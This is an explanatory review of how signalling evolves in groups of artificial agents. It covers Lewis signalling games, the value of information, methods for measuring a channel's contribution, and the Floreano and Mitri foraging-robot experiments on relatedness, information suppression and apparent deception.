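# How signalling evolves in groups of artificial agents, and how to measure what it contributes

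## Signals, cues and what it means for a signal to help a group

Emergent communication is the study of how artificial agents come to coordinate using signals whose meaning no designer fixed in advance. The agents may be physical robots, simulated robots or neural networks that play a computer game. Each can affect what the others perceive, for example with a lamp, a tone or a list of numbers that the software passes between them. The experimenter rewards a result, such as time spent at food, and leaves open how the agents use their signals. Biologists are interested because they can almost never watch a signalling system begin in animals. Engineers want teams of machines that coordinate without a hand-written protocol.

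Most of the experiments come from two research traditions. Evolutionary robotics develops robots' control programs by repeated selection. Multi-agent reinforcement learning lets several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. In both, agents often end up flashing or sending messages in a regular way, but this does not show that the signals made the group successful. Agents can emit signals that no agent uses, and they can come to depend on signals even though they would have found another way to succeed without them.

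### Signals and cues

In biology, a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. Smit (2016) gives this definition in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, taking it from the language-evolution researcher Thomas Scott-Phillips, who adapted it from earlier work. A *cue* also causes a response, but it arose for some other reason. Smit gives the example of a predator's height, which alarms prey but did not evolve to do so. Coercion is the reverse case, as when a push evolved to move another animal but the animal that gives way has no adaptation for being pushed.

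The distinction carries over to machines if training can stand in for natural selection. A *signal* is a behaviour or emission that selection or training has shaped because of its effect on others who perceive it. Suppose that robots search an arena for food and stop when they find some. A cluster of stationary robots then marks the food, and a robot that heads for clusters will feed more often. The cluster is a cue, because the robots stopped to feed, not to attract others. If the robots also carry lamps, and flashing over food has spread through the population because it attracted team-mates, the flash is a signal. A signal that reliably correlates with some state of the world, as this flash does with food, is *referential*.

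In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) instead define signals as what an emitter produces intentionally. The historical definition is easier to apply, because the experimenter knows exactly what selection rewarded, whereas intention is hard to establish in a small neural network.

The *channel* is the route by which one agent's output reaches another's input. Experimenters usually provide one, but agents can also use others, such as visible movement. Quinn showed in a 2001 simulation that coordinated behaviour can become communicative without a dedicated channel.

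### How a controller evolves, and how one learns

The controller in most of these experiments is an artificial neural network, a series of simple calculations that turns sensor readings into motor speeds and, where there is a channel, an emission. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each stage, and nobody sets these by hand.

Evolution starts from a population of networks with random weights. Each network drives a robot, or copies of it drive a whole team, through several trials, and its average score is its *fitness*. In each generation, the algorithm keeps some of the fittest networks unchanged and produces the rest by mixing the weights of fit parents and adding small random mutations. Weights stay fixed while a robot is running. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved networks of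 1,768 weights for pairs of simulated robots, with a population of 48 over 150 generations. The ten best networks passed on unchanged, and the other 38 places went to offspring of parents drawn from the best 25. Fitness was the share of time that the two robots spent over food, averaged over six one-minute trials. Signalling itself did not add to the score. If it had, the experimenter could not have distinguished a signal that evolved from one that the scoring imposed.

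Two further choices in such experiments affect whether reliable signals evolve. One is how genetically alike the members of a group are (relatedness), and the other is whether the best individuals or the best groups reproduce (the level of selection).

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's controller as the agent gains experience. The simplest version needs no neural network. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2022), every agent has sixteen possible strategies, each with a starting weight of 5, and picks among them with probability proportional to the weights. The agent adds whatever a strategy earns to that strategy's weight. A strategy that earns 1 on its first use therefore rises from a weight of 5 to 6, and its chance of selection rises from 6.25% to about 7.4% (leaving aside the model's discount on old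 weights and its rate of random error). Neural-network agents learn on the same principle. After a batch of experience, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by a higher *return*, the summed reward, become more probable.

Sharing one reward makes learning harder for a team, because each learner must work out how much its own action contributed to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Cazenille and colleagues explain that an exact answer requires comparing the performance of every possible subset of the team, and the number of subsets doubles with each added agent. Evolutionary experiments often avoid the problem by using teams of clones, which reduces the task to finding one good set of weights.

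### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis devised the standard model of communication between parties with a common interest. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) sets it out in full. Nature picks a state of the world. A sender observes the state and sends a signal; a receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. The signals have no meaning at first. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

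In the smallest version there are two states, two signals and two acts. Let food lie in a left-hand patch with probability 0.8 and in a right-hand patch with probability 0.2. The sender sees where the food is and shows a red or a blue light, and the receiver goes left or right. Sender and receiver have four strategies each, which gives these average payoffs to both:

| Sender | Receiver: red left, blue right | Receiver: red right, blue left | Receiver: always left | Receiver: always right |
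|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for left, blue for right | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Blue for left, red for right | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always red | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always blue | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two cells with a payoff of 1 are what Lewis called *signalling systems*. Which colour stands for which patch is a convention, since both arrangements earn the full payoff. In the "always left" column, the receiver ignores the light, so every sender strategy earns 0.8. When the senders also ignore the state, the result is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which no information passes and neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

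Lewis assumed rational players who share knowledge of the game. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple forms of learning. In the usual equation for selection, the replicator dynamics, the population share *x* of a strategy changes at the rate *x* × (the strategy's fitness − the average fitness). The same equation describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning, which is one reason to expect evolved and trained agents to meet similar obstacles.

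Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of the 2010 book *Signals*, that when the two states are equally likely, almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to a signalling system. Receivers who ignore the light earn 0.5. A few mutants who respond to it also earn 0.5 against senders who flash at random, so selection does not remove them. They earn more when they meet senders whose flashes depend on the state.

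When one state is more common than the other, selection can prevent useful signalling from evolving. In the food example, receivers who always go left earn 0.8. If half the senders always show red and half always show blue, a mutant receiver who follows the lights goes the wrong way half the time and earns 0.5, so selection removes it before any useful sender can spread. Skyrms reports a calculation from Hofbauer and Huttegger's *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (2008) that a little mutation is enough to dislodge pooling if the more common state has a probability below about 0.78 or 0.79. Above that threshold, populations that start near pooling stay there. The food example, at 0.8, is just above it. The threshold assumes that senders and receivers mutate at the same rate. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable whatever the probabilities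 of the states.

### Why silence can last

The Lewis game still makes communication easier to evolve than it is, because it gives the players the roles of sender and receiver and a set of signals before evolution starts. Real signals have to evolve without these, and sending is useless until someone responds, and vice versa. *How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) analysed this problem mathematically and showed that non-interaction is evolutionarily stable, so a population in that state resists invasion by mutants who signal or respond. Communication may therefore fail to appear even where both parties would benefit from it.

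Costs make it harder for signalling to start. *Evolution of communication by natural selection* (Blythe, 2025) states that when signals and responses are both costly, neither will evolve unless the other is already in place. Numbers from Skyrms illustrate this. The rarer state has probability 1/3, sending the signal for it costs 0.3, and paying attention costs the receiver 0.1. A silent sender and an inattentive receiver who always acts for the common state each earn 2/3, or about 0.67. If only the sender changes and starts signalling in the rare state, the signal costs it 0.3 a third of the time, so it loses 0.1 on average. If only the receiver changes and starts listening, it also loses 0.1, since it hears only silence. If both switched together, each would earn 0.9. If signals and attention were free, a lone mutant of the right kind would lose nothing, and chance could move the population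 some way out of silence.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested the deadlock in a simulation that began with no signals. Agents moved about a grid with food at random places, and each had a light. Four inherited numbers governed an agent's behaviour: how often it used the light, how closely the light depended on food, how often it moved, and how strongly it moved towards lights. Only agents with identical settings could see one another's lights, which removed any incentive to deceive. All four numbers started at zero, and none ever rose above 0.1. Communication did not emerge in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have benefited the agents. Conflict of interest cannot explain the failure, because the design excluded it. Selection could not favour signalling until agents responded to signals, and could not favour responding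 until there were signals to respond to.

The deadlock therefore depends on starting conditions, and controllers in robot experiments seldom start with neither a signal nor a response. A network with random weights lights its lamp at arbitrary moments and turns in arbitrary directions when it sees a lamp, so some teams in the first generation will show a weak, accidental link between light and food. Selection can build on that link, but it may also suppress it, because a light unrelated to food misleads the robots that follow it. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020) describes the main challenge in evolving communication for robots as finding a signal and a suitable response at the same time, since each alone is useless or harmful.

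### How a cue breaks the deadlock

A cue allows signalling to evolve with only the signaller or the receiver changing at each step, because the cue already exists for another reason. The robots that stop at food evolved to stand still because it lets them feed, whether or not others respond. Once groups of stationary robots reliably mark food, a mutant that approaches them benefits immediately, even though no robot is signalling, and the response spreads. Any change that makes a feeding robot easier to notice, such as a lit lamp, will then attract team-mates. If the feeding robot or its relatives benefit from the company, selection favours that change too, and the cue becomes a signal.

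A cue can evolve into a signal, a process biologists call ritualization. Smit gives the standard example of bared teeth in dogs. A dog must draw back its lips to bite, so bared teeth predicted a bite, and animals that noticed could flee or threaten back in time. Selection then acted on the display until it became a threat in its own right. In sensory manipulation, the response exists first and the signal evolves to exploit it. For example, if female insects are already inclined to take large prey, a male can gain an opportunity to mate by offering it. Scott-Phillips and colleagues found that the conditions for sensory manipulation are more stringent, which is consistent with ritualization being observed more often. A receiver benefits from attending to a cue because it carries information, but may gain nothing from responding to a manipulation.

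Communication could emerge by either route when Blythe and Scott-Phillips ran the grid simulation, starting with agents that already lit up on food or agents that already moved towards lights. It emerged more readily from agents that already lit up, partly because an agent that moves more finds more food even if nobody signals, whereas flashing has no such side benefit. Selection therefore increased movement, and the response to lights came along with it. When the experimenters removed the advantage of moving about, the difference between the two starting points largely disappeared.

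Evolved agents have developed signals from cues without the experimenter pushing them to. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* reports agents that had to learn from others about food at a distance. When a forager returned to the nest and how long it stayed were at first by-products of where it had been. These cues quickly became signals, which the paper attributes to their building on an existing behaviour. Signalling by strength, which needed sender and receiver to change together, never evolved when the agents could use timing.

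Learning may offer other routes to communication. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) describes a statistical learning model with few built-in constraints in which communication emerges spontaneously. Humans can also get past the deadlock in a way the grid agents could not. In experiments equivalent to the simulation's blank start, people created new signals, and Blythe and Scott-Phillips credit this to people's ability to make it plain that they are trying to communicate.

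### What information is worth

Even a signal with attentive receivers may bring a group nothing, because the receivers may know enough already. Decision theory measures this by the *value of information*: the best score attainable with a piece of information minus the best score attainable without it. For a message *m*, an act *a* and a payoff that depends on the act and the state of the world:

value = Σₘ P(*m*) × maxₐ E[payoff of *a* | *m*] − maxₐ E[payoff of *a*]

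The value of information to a receiver is the average payoff from taking the best act after each possible message, minus the payoff from the best single act without a message. This value is never negative, since a receiver can always ignore a message, and *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) proves that it is zero exactly when the message leaves the best act unchanged. This holds when gathering information doesn't reduce the receiver's payoff. When it does, gathering information may not be worthwhile, according to *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*.

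In the two-patch example, food is on the left 80% of the time and a correct guess has a payoff of 1. If the sender's light, red for left and blue for right, is correct 75% of the time, then in 100 trials the food is on the left in 80, on average, with a red light in 60 of these and a blue light in 20. It is on the right in the other 20, with a blue light in 15 and a red light in 5. The food is therefore on the left in 60 of the 65 trials with a red light, and in 20 of the 35 with a blue light, a probability of 0.57. The value of the signal is zero because the best receiver goes left whichever light it sees and scores 0.8, while a receiver that follows the light scores 0.75.

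Yet the light does carry information. Its mutual information with the state, which measures how much seeing the light reduces uncertainty about the state, is about 0.12 bits. An observer who only compared the lights with the position of the food would find a clear statistical relation. Researchers who train agents distinguish *positive signalling*, when messages are statistically related to what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, when the receiver's behaviour changes with the messages.

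The general rule for this game is that the common state is still the better bet after a contrary signal unless the signal's reliability is greater than the probability of the common state. McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, derived the same rule for animals and tested it on captive blue jays, which had to choose between two stimuli while a third indicated, with varying reliability, which was correct. The jays followed the signal roughly when the rule predicted, but they were biased towards the more common option and sometimes ignored a signal that would have helped them.

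The rule implies that a signal's reliability must pass a threshold before selection can favour following it. A perfect light would raise the receiver's score from 0.8 to 1, but improving reliability from 50% to 80% adds nothing, so selection does not favour gradual improvements over that range. Higher stakes in the rarer case lower the threshold. If food on the right were worth 2 instead of 1, a receiver that followed the 75% light would average 0.9, against 0.8 for always going left, so the light would be worth 0.1. Skyrms similarly notes that ignoring predators is a mistake even though they may be rare.

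A cue's value also depends on how success is scored. When lineages multiply over many generations in a changing environment, spreading risks can be better than always betting on the most likely state. *The fitness value of information* shows that, under those conditions, even a weakly informative cue can be worth exactly its mutual information, but never more. Robot experiments normally average scores over separate trials, so the simpler calculation applies to them.

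### Taking the channel away

Experimenters measure what a channel does for a group by removing it, and the result depends on when they remove it. A *no-channel control* is a population that evolves or trains without the channel from the start. *Silencing* switches the channel off in agents that have finished evolving or training with it. *Scrambling* lets the messages arrive but replaces their content or direction with random values. The channel's *contribution* is performance with the channel minus the performance of the no-channel control. The agents' *dependence* on the channel is the performance they lose when silenced after evolving or training with it.

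Contribution and dependence can differ widely for the same light, even in the game with two patches. Suppose the light is now right 90% of the time, so receivers follow it and score 0.9. A population that evolved without lights would learn to go left and score 0.8, so the light's contribution is 0.1. If we instead silence the agents after they have evolved, receivers meet trials without a light for the first time, and selection has never shaped what they do in them. If they happen to go left, they score 0.8 and the dependence is 0.1. If they happen to stand still, they score nothing and the dependence is 0.9. Scrambling the light by coin toss sends receivers left half the time, for a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.4.

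A robot experiment by Montes-Gonzalez shows a gap of this kind. The two-robot team was evolved three times in a small arena. In one run the robots evolved a light-like one-bit signal that they emitted almost only over food, and the team scored 0.588. Silencing them cut the score to 0.460, a drop of 0.128. In another run the robots never emitted a signal, yet the team scored 0.574, only 0.014 less than the signalling team. The silent team is an imperfect substitute for a no-channel control, since it had a channel and did not use it, and one run of each kind cannot show how often either outcome occurs. The gap arises because agents that develop without signals have time to find another solution as they evolve, such as a better search path, while agents silenced after evolution do not.

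Silencing can mislead in a second way, even if the signal carries no information. Montes-Gonzalez warns that when a robot transmits almost continuously, its partner's network may come to rely on the input as if it were a constant. Suppose the input for "partner is emitting" is 1 in nearly every time step. The network's other weights will have adjusted to that value, and part of the drive to the wheels may come from it. When the experimenter sets the input to 0, the wheels may slow or the robot may turn in circles because it has lost a familiar input, even though the signal never conveyed anything about food.

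Scrambling partly answers this objection, because the receiver still gets a signal. In the same study, the scrambled signal came at the usual times but from a random direction, so it showed that the partner had emitted but not where the partner was. Scrambling has its own bias, though, because a receiver that relies on the signal will follow the false directions. The signalling team scored lower with random directions (0.353) than with no signal. The loss reflects both how much the receivers rely on the content and the harm that false content does. Montes-Gonzalez therefore interprets the silenced and scrambled scores together, along with how often the robots emitted on and off the food.

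Dependence can also understate a channel's contribution. A channel may help agents early on, for instance by bringing them together at food often enough for them to learn to stay there, and fall out of use once they have learned. Silencing the finished agents would then not lower their performance, although agents without the channel might never have performed as well. Only the no-channel control would reveal the difference. That control takes more computation because it requires several new evolution or training runs, since runs that start from the same conditions can end in different strategies. Each of the two-robot runs took about six hours on a desktop computer, while silencing a finished team takes only a new set of trials.

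## Foraging robots with blue lights: when signalling helps and when it deceives

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten simulated robots that searched for food and could emit blue light. They bred the robots in four different ways, repeated each 20 times from new random genomes, and repeated the whole experiment with the lights disabled as a control. This made 160 runs of 500 generations each. With 100 colonies per generation and ten one-minute trials per colony, that came to 80 million trials, so they evolved the robots in a physics-based simulation. They then loaded finished controllers into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

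### The arena and the controller

The arena was a square with three-metre sides. A food source stood a metre from one corner and a poison source a metre from the opposite corner. Both emitted red light that a robot could see from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell food from poison only by driving onto the paper disc under a source, which was grey for food and black for poison. A trial lasted 1,200 time steps of 50 milliseconds. A robot gained a point for each time step on the food disc and lost a point for each one on the poison disc. A colony's performance was the average score of its robots.

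A robot that heads for the nearest red light may well arrive at the poison, so it can gain from a team-mate that has already found the food and shows where it is. Emitting light carried no direct penalty, but at most eight of the ten robots fitted around the food, and robots sometimes pushed one another off it. A robot that lit up at the food could therefore attract the team-mate that would take its place.

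Each robot's controller was a neural network with ten inputs, three outputs and no layer in between. Two inputs registered food and poison. They jumped to 1 on contact and then shrank by 5% per time step, which gave the robot a memory of the contact that faded within a few seconds. The other eight inputs measured the red light and the blue light in each quarter of the robot's all-round view. Two outputs set the speeds of the left and right tracks, and the robot lit up whenever the third output was above zero. Every input fed every output, which made 30 weights, each encoded by an eight-bit gene as a value between −1 and 1.

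A few of these genes are enough for a signalling system. If the weight from the food input to the light output is strongly positive, the robot lights up when it reaches food. If the weight from "blue light on the left" to the right track is positive, blue light on the left speeds up the right track and the robot turns left, towards the light. Reversing the sign of that weight makes the robot turn away.

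### Clones and strangers, individuals and colonies

The breeding conditions combined two levels of relatedness with two levels of selection. In colonies of clones (relatedness 1), all ten robots had the same genome. In colonies of unrelated robots (relatedness 0), each robot had its own genome, and the experimenters assigned robots to colonies at random. Under individual selection, the best 200 of the population's 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation. Under colony selection, the parents were all 200 robots from the 20 best colonies.

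Both choices affect how much fitness a robot loses by signalling. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's own fitness and raises that of another. Under Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, a gene for such an act spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between actor and recipient, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains and *c* is the fitness the actor loses.

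If a robot lights up at the food and loses its place to a clone, it loses nothing genetically, because the clone carries the same genome. If it loses its place to an unrelated robot under individual selection, it has helped a competitor. Under colony selection, either all ten robots in a colony become parents or none do, so unrelated robots can also gain from helping one another. Reliable signals should therefore evolve in every condition except when unrelated robots are selected individually.

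### What the lights added

Without lights, foraging improved greatly in all four conditions, and more than half the robots found the food within the first 30 seconds. Mitri's doctoral thesis from the same project, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), gives the percentage by which populations with lights did better or worse than these controls, averaged over the last 50 generations. All four differences are statistically significant.

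| Colonies | Parents chosen as | Performance without lights | Change with lights | Where the robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Highest | +14.1% | At food in 12 runs, at poison in 8 |
| Clones | Individuals | Intermediate | +16.7% | At food or at poison |
| Strangers | Colonies | Lowest | +7.1% | At food or at poison |
| Strangers | Individuals | Intermediate | −4.7% | Away from food |

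The lights improved the robots' performance in the three conditions where theory predicted reliable signals, and reduced it among strangers selected as individuals. That loss is a counterexample to the general lesson Cambier and colleagues draw in their review, that communication evolves to give populations an advantage over those that evolved without it. The review describes the gain from signalling in this experiment but not the loss.

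Floreano and colleagues gave every population a signalling score and a response score. The signalling score was the share of time that robots were lit on the food disc minus the share of time that they were lit on the poison disc. For the response score, the researchers placed each robot 50 centimetres from a stationary, lit robot and checked after ten time steps whether it had moved closer or further away.

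Among clones selected as colonies, the two scores were correlated (rank correlation 0.74). In all 12 populations that signalled at food, the robots approached blue light, and in seven of the eight that signalled at poison, they avoided it. All but one of these populations had evolved one of two matching pairs of signal and response, much like the two signalling systems in Lewis's game.

### Why the food signal worked better, and why colonies kept the other one

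Colonies that signalled at food averaged 259.6 and colonies that signalled at poison averaged 197.0, whereas Lewis's two systems do equally well. On Mitri's scale, where 1 would mean that every robot spent every time step on food, these scores are 0.43 and 0.33. Crowding alone keeps a colony of ten below 0.8.

Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A robot at the food can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and its blue light stays visible even when the robots crowded around the food block its red light. A robot that stays at the poison to warn others loses a point with every time step.

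The paper does not compare each strategy with the no-channel control, but its published averages allow an estimate. Among clones selected as colonies, the twelve food-signalling runs averaged 259.6 and the eight poison-signalling runs 197.0, giving an overall mean of about 235. If the lights raised the mean by 14.1%, the controls must have averaged about 206. By this estimate, colonies that signalled at food averaged roughly a quarter more than the controls, while those that signalled at poison did no better than the controls. The estimate is rough because one of the eight poison-signalling populations did not avoid blue light, and the paper does not make clear whether the 197.0 includes it.

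In the colonies that signalled poison, robots were lit for 82.3% of the time that they detected it, and their team-mates moved away from the light. These colonies therefore had positive signalling and positive listening, yet the channel seems to have contributed nothing to their score. The average of +14.1% does not show this because it combines two outcomes.

None of the eight populations changed to the better system in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response makes things worse. Suppose a colony signals at poison and its robots avoid blue light. If a mutation makes them light up at food instead, the signal drives them away from the food. If a mutation instead makes them approach blue light, they gather at the poison. Only changing both at once would help, and that is unlikely. Biologists picture this as two fitness peaks with a valley between them, which selection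 cannot cross because each step into the valley lowers fitness.

The valley is shallower in colonies that signal less, because a mutant with the wrong response to the signal seldom suffers for it. Poison signallers lit up at poison only 18.3% of the time among clones selected as individuals, and 24.0% among strangers selected as colonies. Their signals were less efficient, and late in the run three of these clone populations and one of the stranger populations changed to signalling at food.

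### Strangers that light up in the wrong place

In all 20 populations of strangers selected as individuals, the robots tended to light up when far from the food. In 17 of these populations, the robots still approached blue light, although one would expect team-mates to avoid or at least ignore a light used this way.

Floreano and colleagues proposed that the attraction to blue light came first. Robots with random genomes light up at arbitrary moments, but once robots have learned to stay at food, most of the light will be there because most of the robots are. Approaching blue light then helps a robot find food. Once robots approach it, a robot that lights up somewhere else draws competitors away from the food. Floreano and colleagues called this strategy deceptive, and pointed out that attraction to blue light declined over the last 200 generations, as would be expected if following the light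 were no longer beneficial.

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tested the first half of this account. It used the same arena and robots, though it describes the controllers as having an eleventh, constant input and so 33 weights. The robots were all unrelated and were selected as individuals. In one experiment each robot's light came on with probability 0.5 at every time step, whatever the robot perceived. Because the robots had no control over their lights, selection could not turn the light into a signal, but the light still became a cue. In every generation after the second, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena because more robots were there. After generation 9 the robots reliably approached blue light.

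### Measuring what the light gave away

Mitri and colleagues measured how much a robot could learn about the position of the food from the blue light it saw. At each time step until the robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from brightest to darkest in blue and noted the rank of the quarter that contained the food. The shares of time steps in which the food lay in the brightest, second, third and darkest quarter are *p*₁ to *p*₄. From these they calculated the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

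H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy is largest, at ln 4 = 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 0 when it is always in a quarter of the same rank. The information index rescales it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

An index of 0 means the light reveals nothing about the direction of the food, and an index of 1 means it reveals the direction completely. Suppose the food is in the brightest quarter in 52% of time steps and in each other quarter in 16%. The entropy is then about 1.22 and the index is 0.12. A robot that always drove towards the brightest quarter would head the right way about twice as often as one that chose a quarter at random.

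The index would be just as high if the food always lay in the darkest quarter, and it does not show whether the robots used the light, so the researchers also measured how the robots responded to it.

### How the robots came to hide the food, and why they never quite did

In a second experiment, the evolving networks controlled the lights. In the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time wherever they were. As they became better at staying at the food, the light there grew stronger, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16. Other robots followed the light and crowded the food, so a robot that stayed dark while feeding kept its place more easily and left more offspring.

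The robots came to light up less often everywhere, especially near the food. The index fell steeply between generations 16 and 46, and from generation 53 on the robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. The light had begun as a by-product of random wiring. By the historical definition it was now a signal, though its evolved function was to reveal little.

However, the index never reached zero, and the robots kept approaching blue light weakly until the end of the run. The average response between generations 36 and 500 was 0.06, on a scale from −1 (constant avoidance) to 1 (constant approach), compared with about 0.2 in the experiment with random lights.

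Mitri and colleagues attribute the information that remains in the light to a feedback. A robot that lights up at food loses its place only if others respond. As the light becomes less informative, attraction to it weakens, and so does the penalty for lighting up. Mutation, at 1% per bit in a 264-bit genome (an average of between two and three changes per offspring), keeps producing robots that light up at food, and selection removes them more slowly as the penalty shrinks. The population settles where the two processes balance, with some information left in the light and some benefit in following it.

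In each generation, the researchers estimated the strength of selection against lighting up at food from how strongly the behaviour was associated with low scores. Selection was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as this explanation requires, but the correlation between selection and attraction averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. When the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250 on, lighting up at food fell from 12% to 8% of the time, as it should if mutation was sustaining it.

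The information in the light did not fall, though. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and a larger share of them gathered at the food, so the spot stayed bright even with fewer lit lamps per robot. A population cannot avoid crowding around the food, even under strong selection to conceal it.

The balance also left the robots behaving very differently from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Mitri and colleagues suggest that weak selection of this kind may explain why signalling varies so much within animal species whose members have conflicting interests.

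### Was it deception?

Having lights lowered the robots' performance by 4.7%, which is puzzling if they could simply ignore a useless light. Mitri traces the loss to robots with extreme responses. The 97.7% of robots whose response to blue light lay between −0.29 and 0.37 performed about as well as the best, at 0.29. The other 2.3%, which were strongly attracted or repelled, scored close to zero. In a population without lights, a gene for an extreme reaction to blue light does no harm because no blue light appears.

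If 97.7% of robots score 0.29 and the rest 0.01, the average is about 2% below 0.29, which is less than half the measured loss. The remaining loss may come from small differences among the other robots that the statistical test could not detect, or from the lights' effect on how the population evolved.

Mitri's thesis reinterprets the original result by distinguishing deceptive signals from unreliable ones. Mitri defines a signal as deceptive if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that do not perceive it, and as unreliable if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that receive the original cue. Mitri concludes that the robots evolved to suppress information that their own crowding gave away, not to deceive one another, and that the light that remained elsewhere in the arena was a side effect. *After 150 years of watching*, a 2022 review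 of research on animal behaviour, still counts the 2007 result as functional deception at a low level of complexity, because the review treats the effect on receivers as sufficient for deception.

"Deception" and "suppression" describe the same behaviour but imply different causes. Deception in Mitri's sense requires selection to favour lighting up away from the food because doing so misdirects other robots. Selection for lighting up less at the food would produce the same pattern, since selection against lights elsewhere would be weak. Lighting declined throughout the arena, which fits suppression better. The experiment did not directly test whether a robot gains by lighting up away from the food.

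### Relatedness by degrees

Two years later, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested levels of relatedness between those of complete strangers and clones. They used colonies of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and selected individuals throughout. They varied relatedness, the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the one sending it, by mixing clones of different genomes in one colony. In a colony with six copies of one genome and one each of two others, a sender belongs to the large group with probability 6/8, and five of its seven team-mates are then its clones, so relatedness is 6/8 × 5/7 = 0.54. Other mixtures gave 0.25 and 0.75. Including strangers (0) and clones (1), there were five levels, and they evolved 30 populations at each.

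The reliability of the signals was measured with the information index, counting only the time steps in which a robot could see some blue light. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and performance rose with reliability (0.84). As relatedness increased, the robots lit up more at food and less at poison or elsewhere. Performance increased up to a relatedness of 0.75 and was no higher among clones.

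Mitri and colleagues tested whether the advantage of relatives came from signalling or from a difference in how well clones and strangers evolve to forage. They evolved further populations whose robots could light up but could not see blue light. Relatedness made no significant difference to these robots' performance, so the advantage of relatives depended on seeing one another's lights.

At relatedness 0, robots that could see the lights did worse than blind ones. The 2007 work found the same loss with a different control. Lights also gave more reliable information in the blind colonies than in colonies where unrelated robots could see them. Selection did not act against lights that no robot could see, so the light from robots crowded around the food remained a reliable cue to its location, though the blind robots could not use it.

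Because it is hard to observe what an animal perceives, many field studies use the frequency of a signal to estimate its reliability. This method would have been misleading for the robots, whose total frequency of lighting did not vary significantly with relatedness. Among clones, the populations that lit up more often performed better (correlation 0.88), while among strangers they performed worse (−0.49). At intermediate levels of relatedness, frequency and performance were unrelated. Frequency became a better guide, and rose with relatedness, when the robots lost 0.04 points for every time step with the light on.

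### How the first generations decide the system

All 20 populations of clones evolved under identical conditions, yet 12 signalled at food and eight at poison. Relatedness and selection cannot explain this split, because the populations differed only by chance, in their starting genomes and later mutations. In 2012 Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, traced how early these chance differences take effect.

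The researchers removed the poison and the red light, so that a robot could detect food only when it stood on it, and gave the robots two colours, blue and green. Each colony consisted of 20 clones, and 20 populations evolved for 1,000 generations. In every population, the robots evolved to light up in one colour about 86% of the time they were on food. The researchers called this the primary colour, whether it was blue or green. In 11 populations the robots used no other signal. In the other nine they also showed the secondary colour while searching, which signalled the absence of food.

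The one-signal populations performed better, spending 0.196 of their time on food against 0.168 for the others. The two kinds had diverged within the first ten generations. In the one-signal populations, the primary colour on food soon became more frequent than the secondary colour elsewhere, which then almost disappeared. In the others, the secondary colour became common before the food signal was established, and it persisted.

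Wischmann and colleagues then blocked each signal separately in every generation of every population. Blocking the primary colour on food lowered performance in both kinds of population. Blocking the secondary colour away from food never harmed the one-signal populations, but it lowered performance in the two-signal populations in every generation after the first. The robots had come to depend on the extra signal almost as soon as it appeared, so a mutation that removed it would then have lowered their performance. This matches the valley between food and poison signalling, except that here the researchers could see the populations enter it.

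A population's performance in isolation did not predict its performance in competition with others. For every pair of populations, ten robots from one shared an arena with ten from the other. The performance of the one-signal populations fell by 43.6%, to 0.111, while that of the two-signal populations, which had done worse in isolation, fell by only 16.1%, to 0.14. Selection had never acted on this ability to compete, since robots from different populations had not met during evolution. The two-signal populations were harder to displace because of the same early accident that had made them less efficient.

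### What the disabled-light control can show

The 2007 controls evolved without lights from the start, so comparing them with the populations that had lights measures what the lights contributed. The comparison is sound within each breeding condition because both sets of 20 populations had the same relatedness and the same rule for choosing parents, and differed only in whether the lights worked. If the populations with lights did better by more than the variation between runs, the lights were the cause.

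Comparisons between the conditions are less reliable, because selection worked better in some than in others even when there were no lights. Floreano and colleagues report that, among the controls, clones selected as colonies did best and strangers selected as colonies did worst. The two groups selected as individuals came in between and did not differ from each other.

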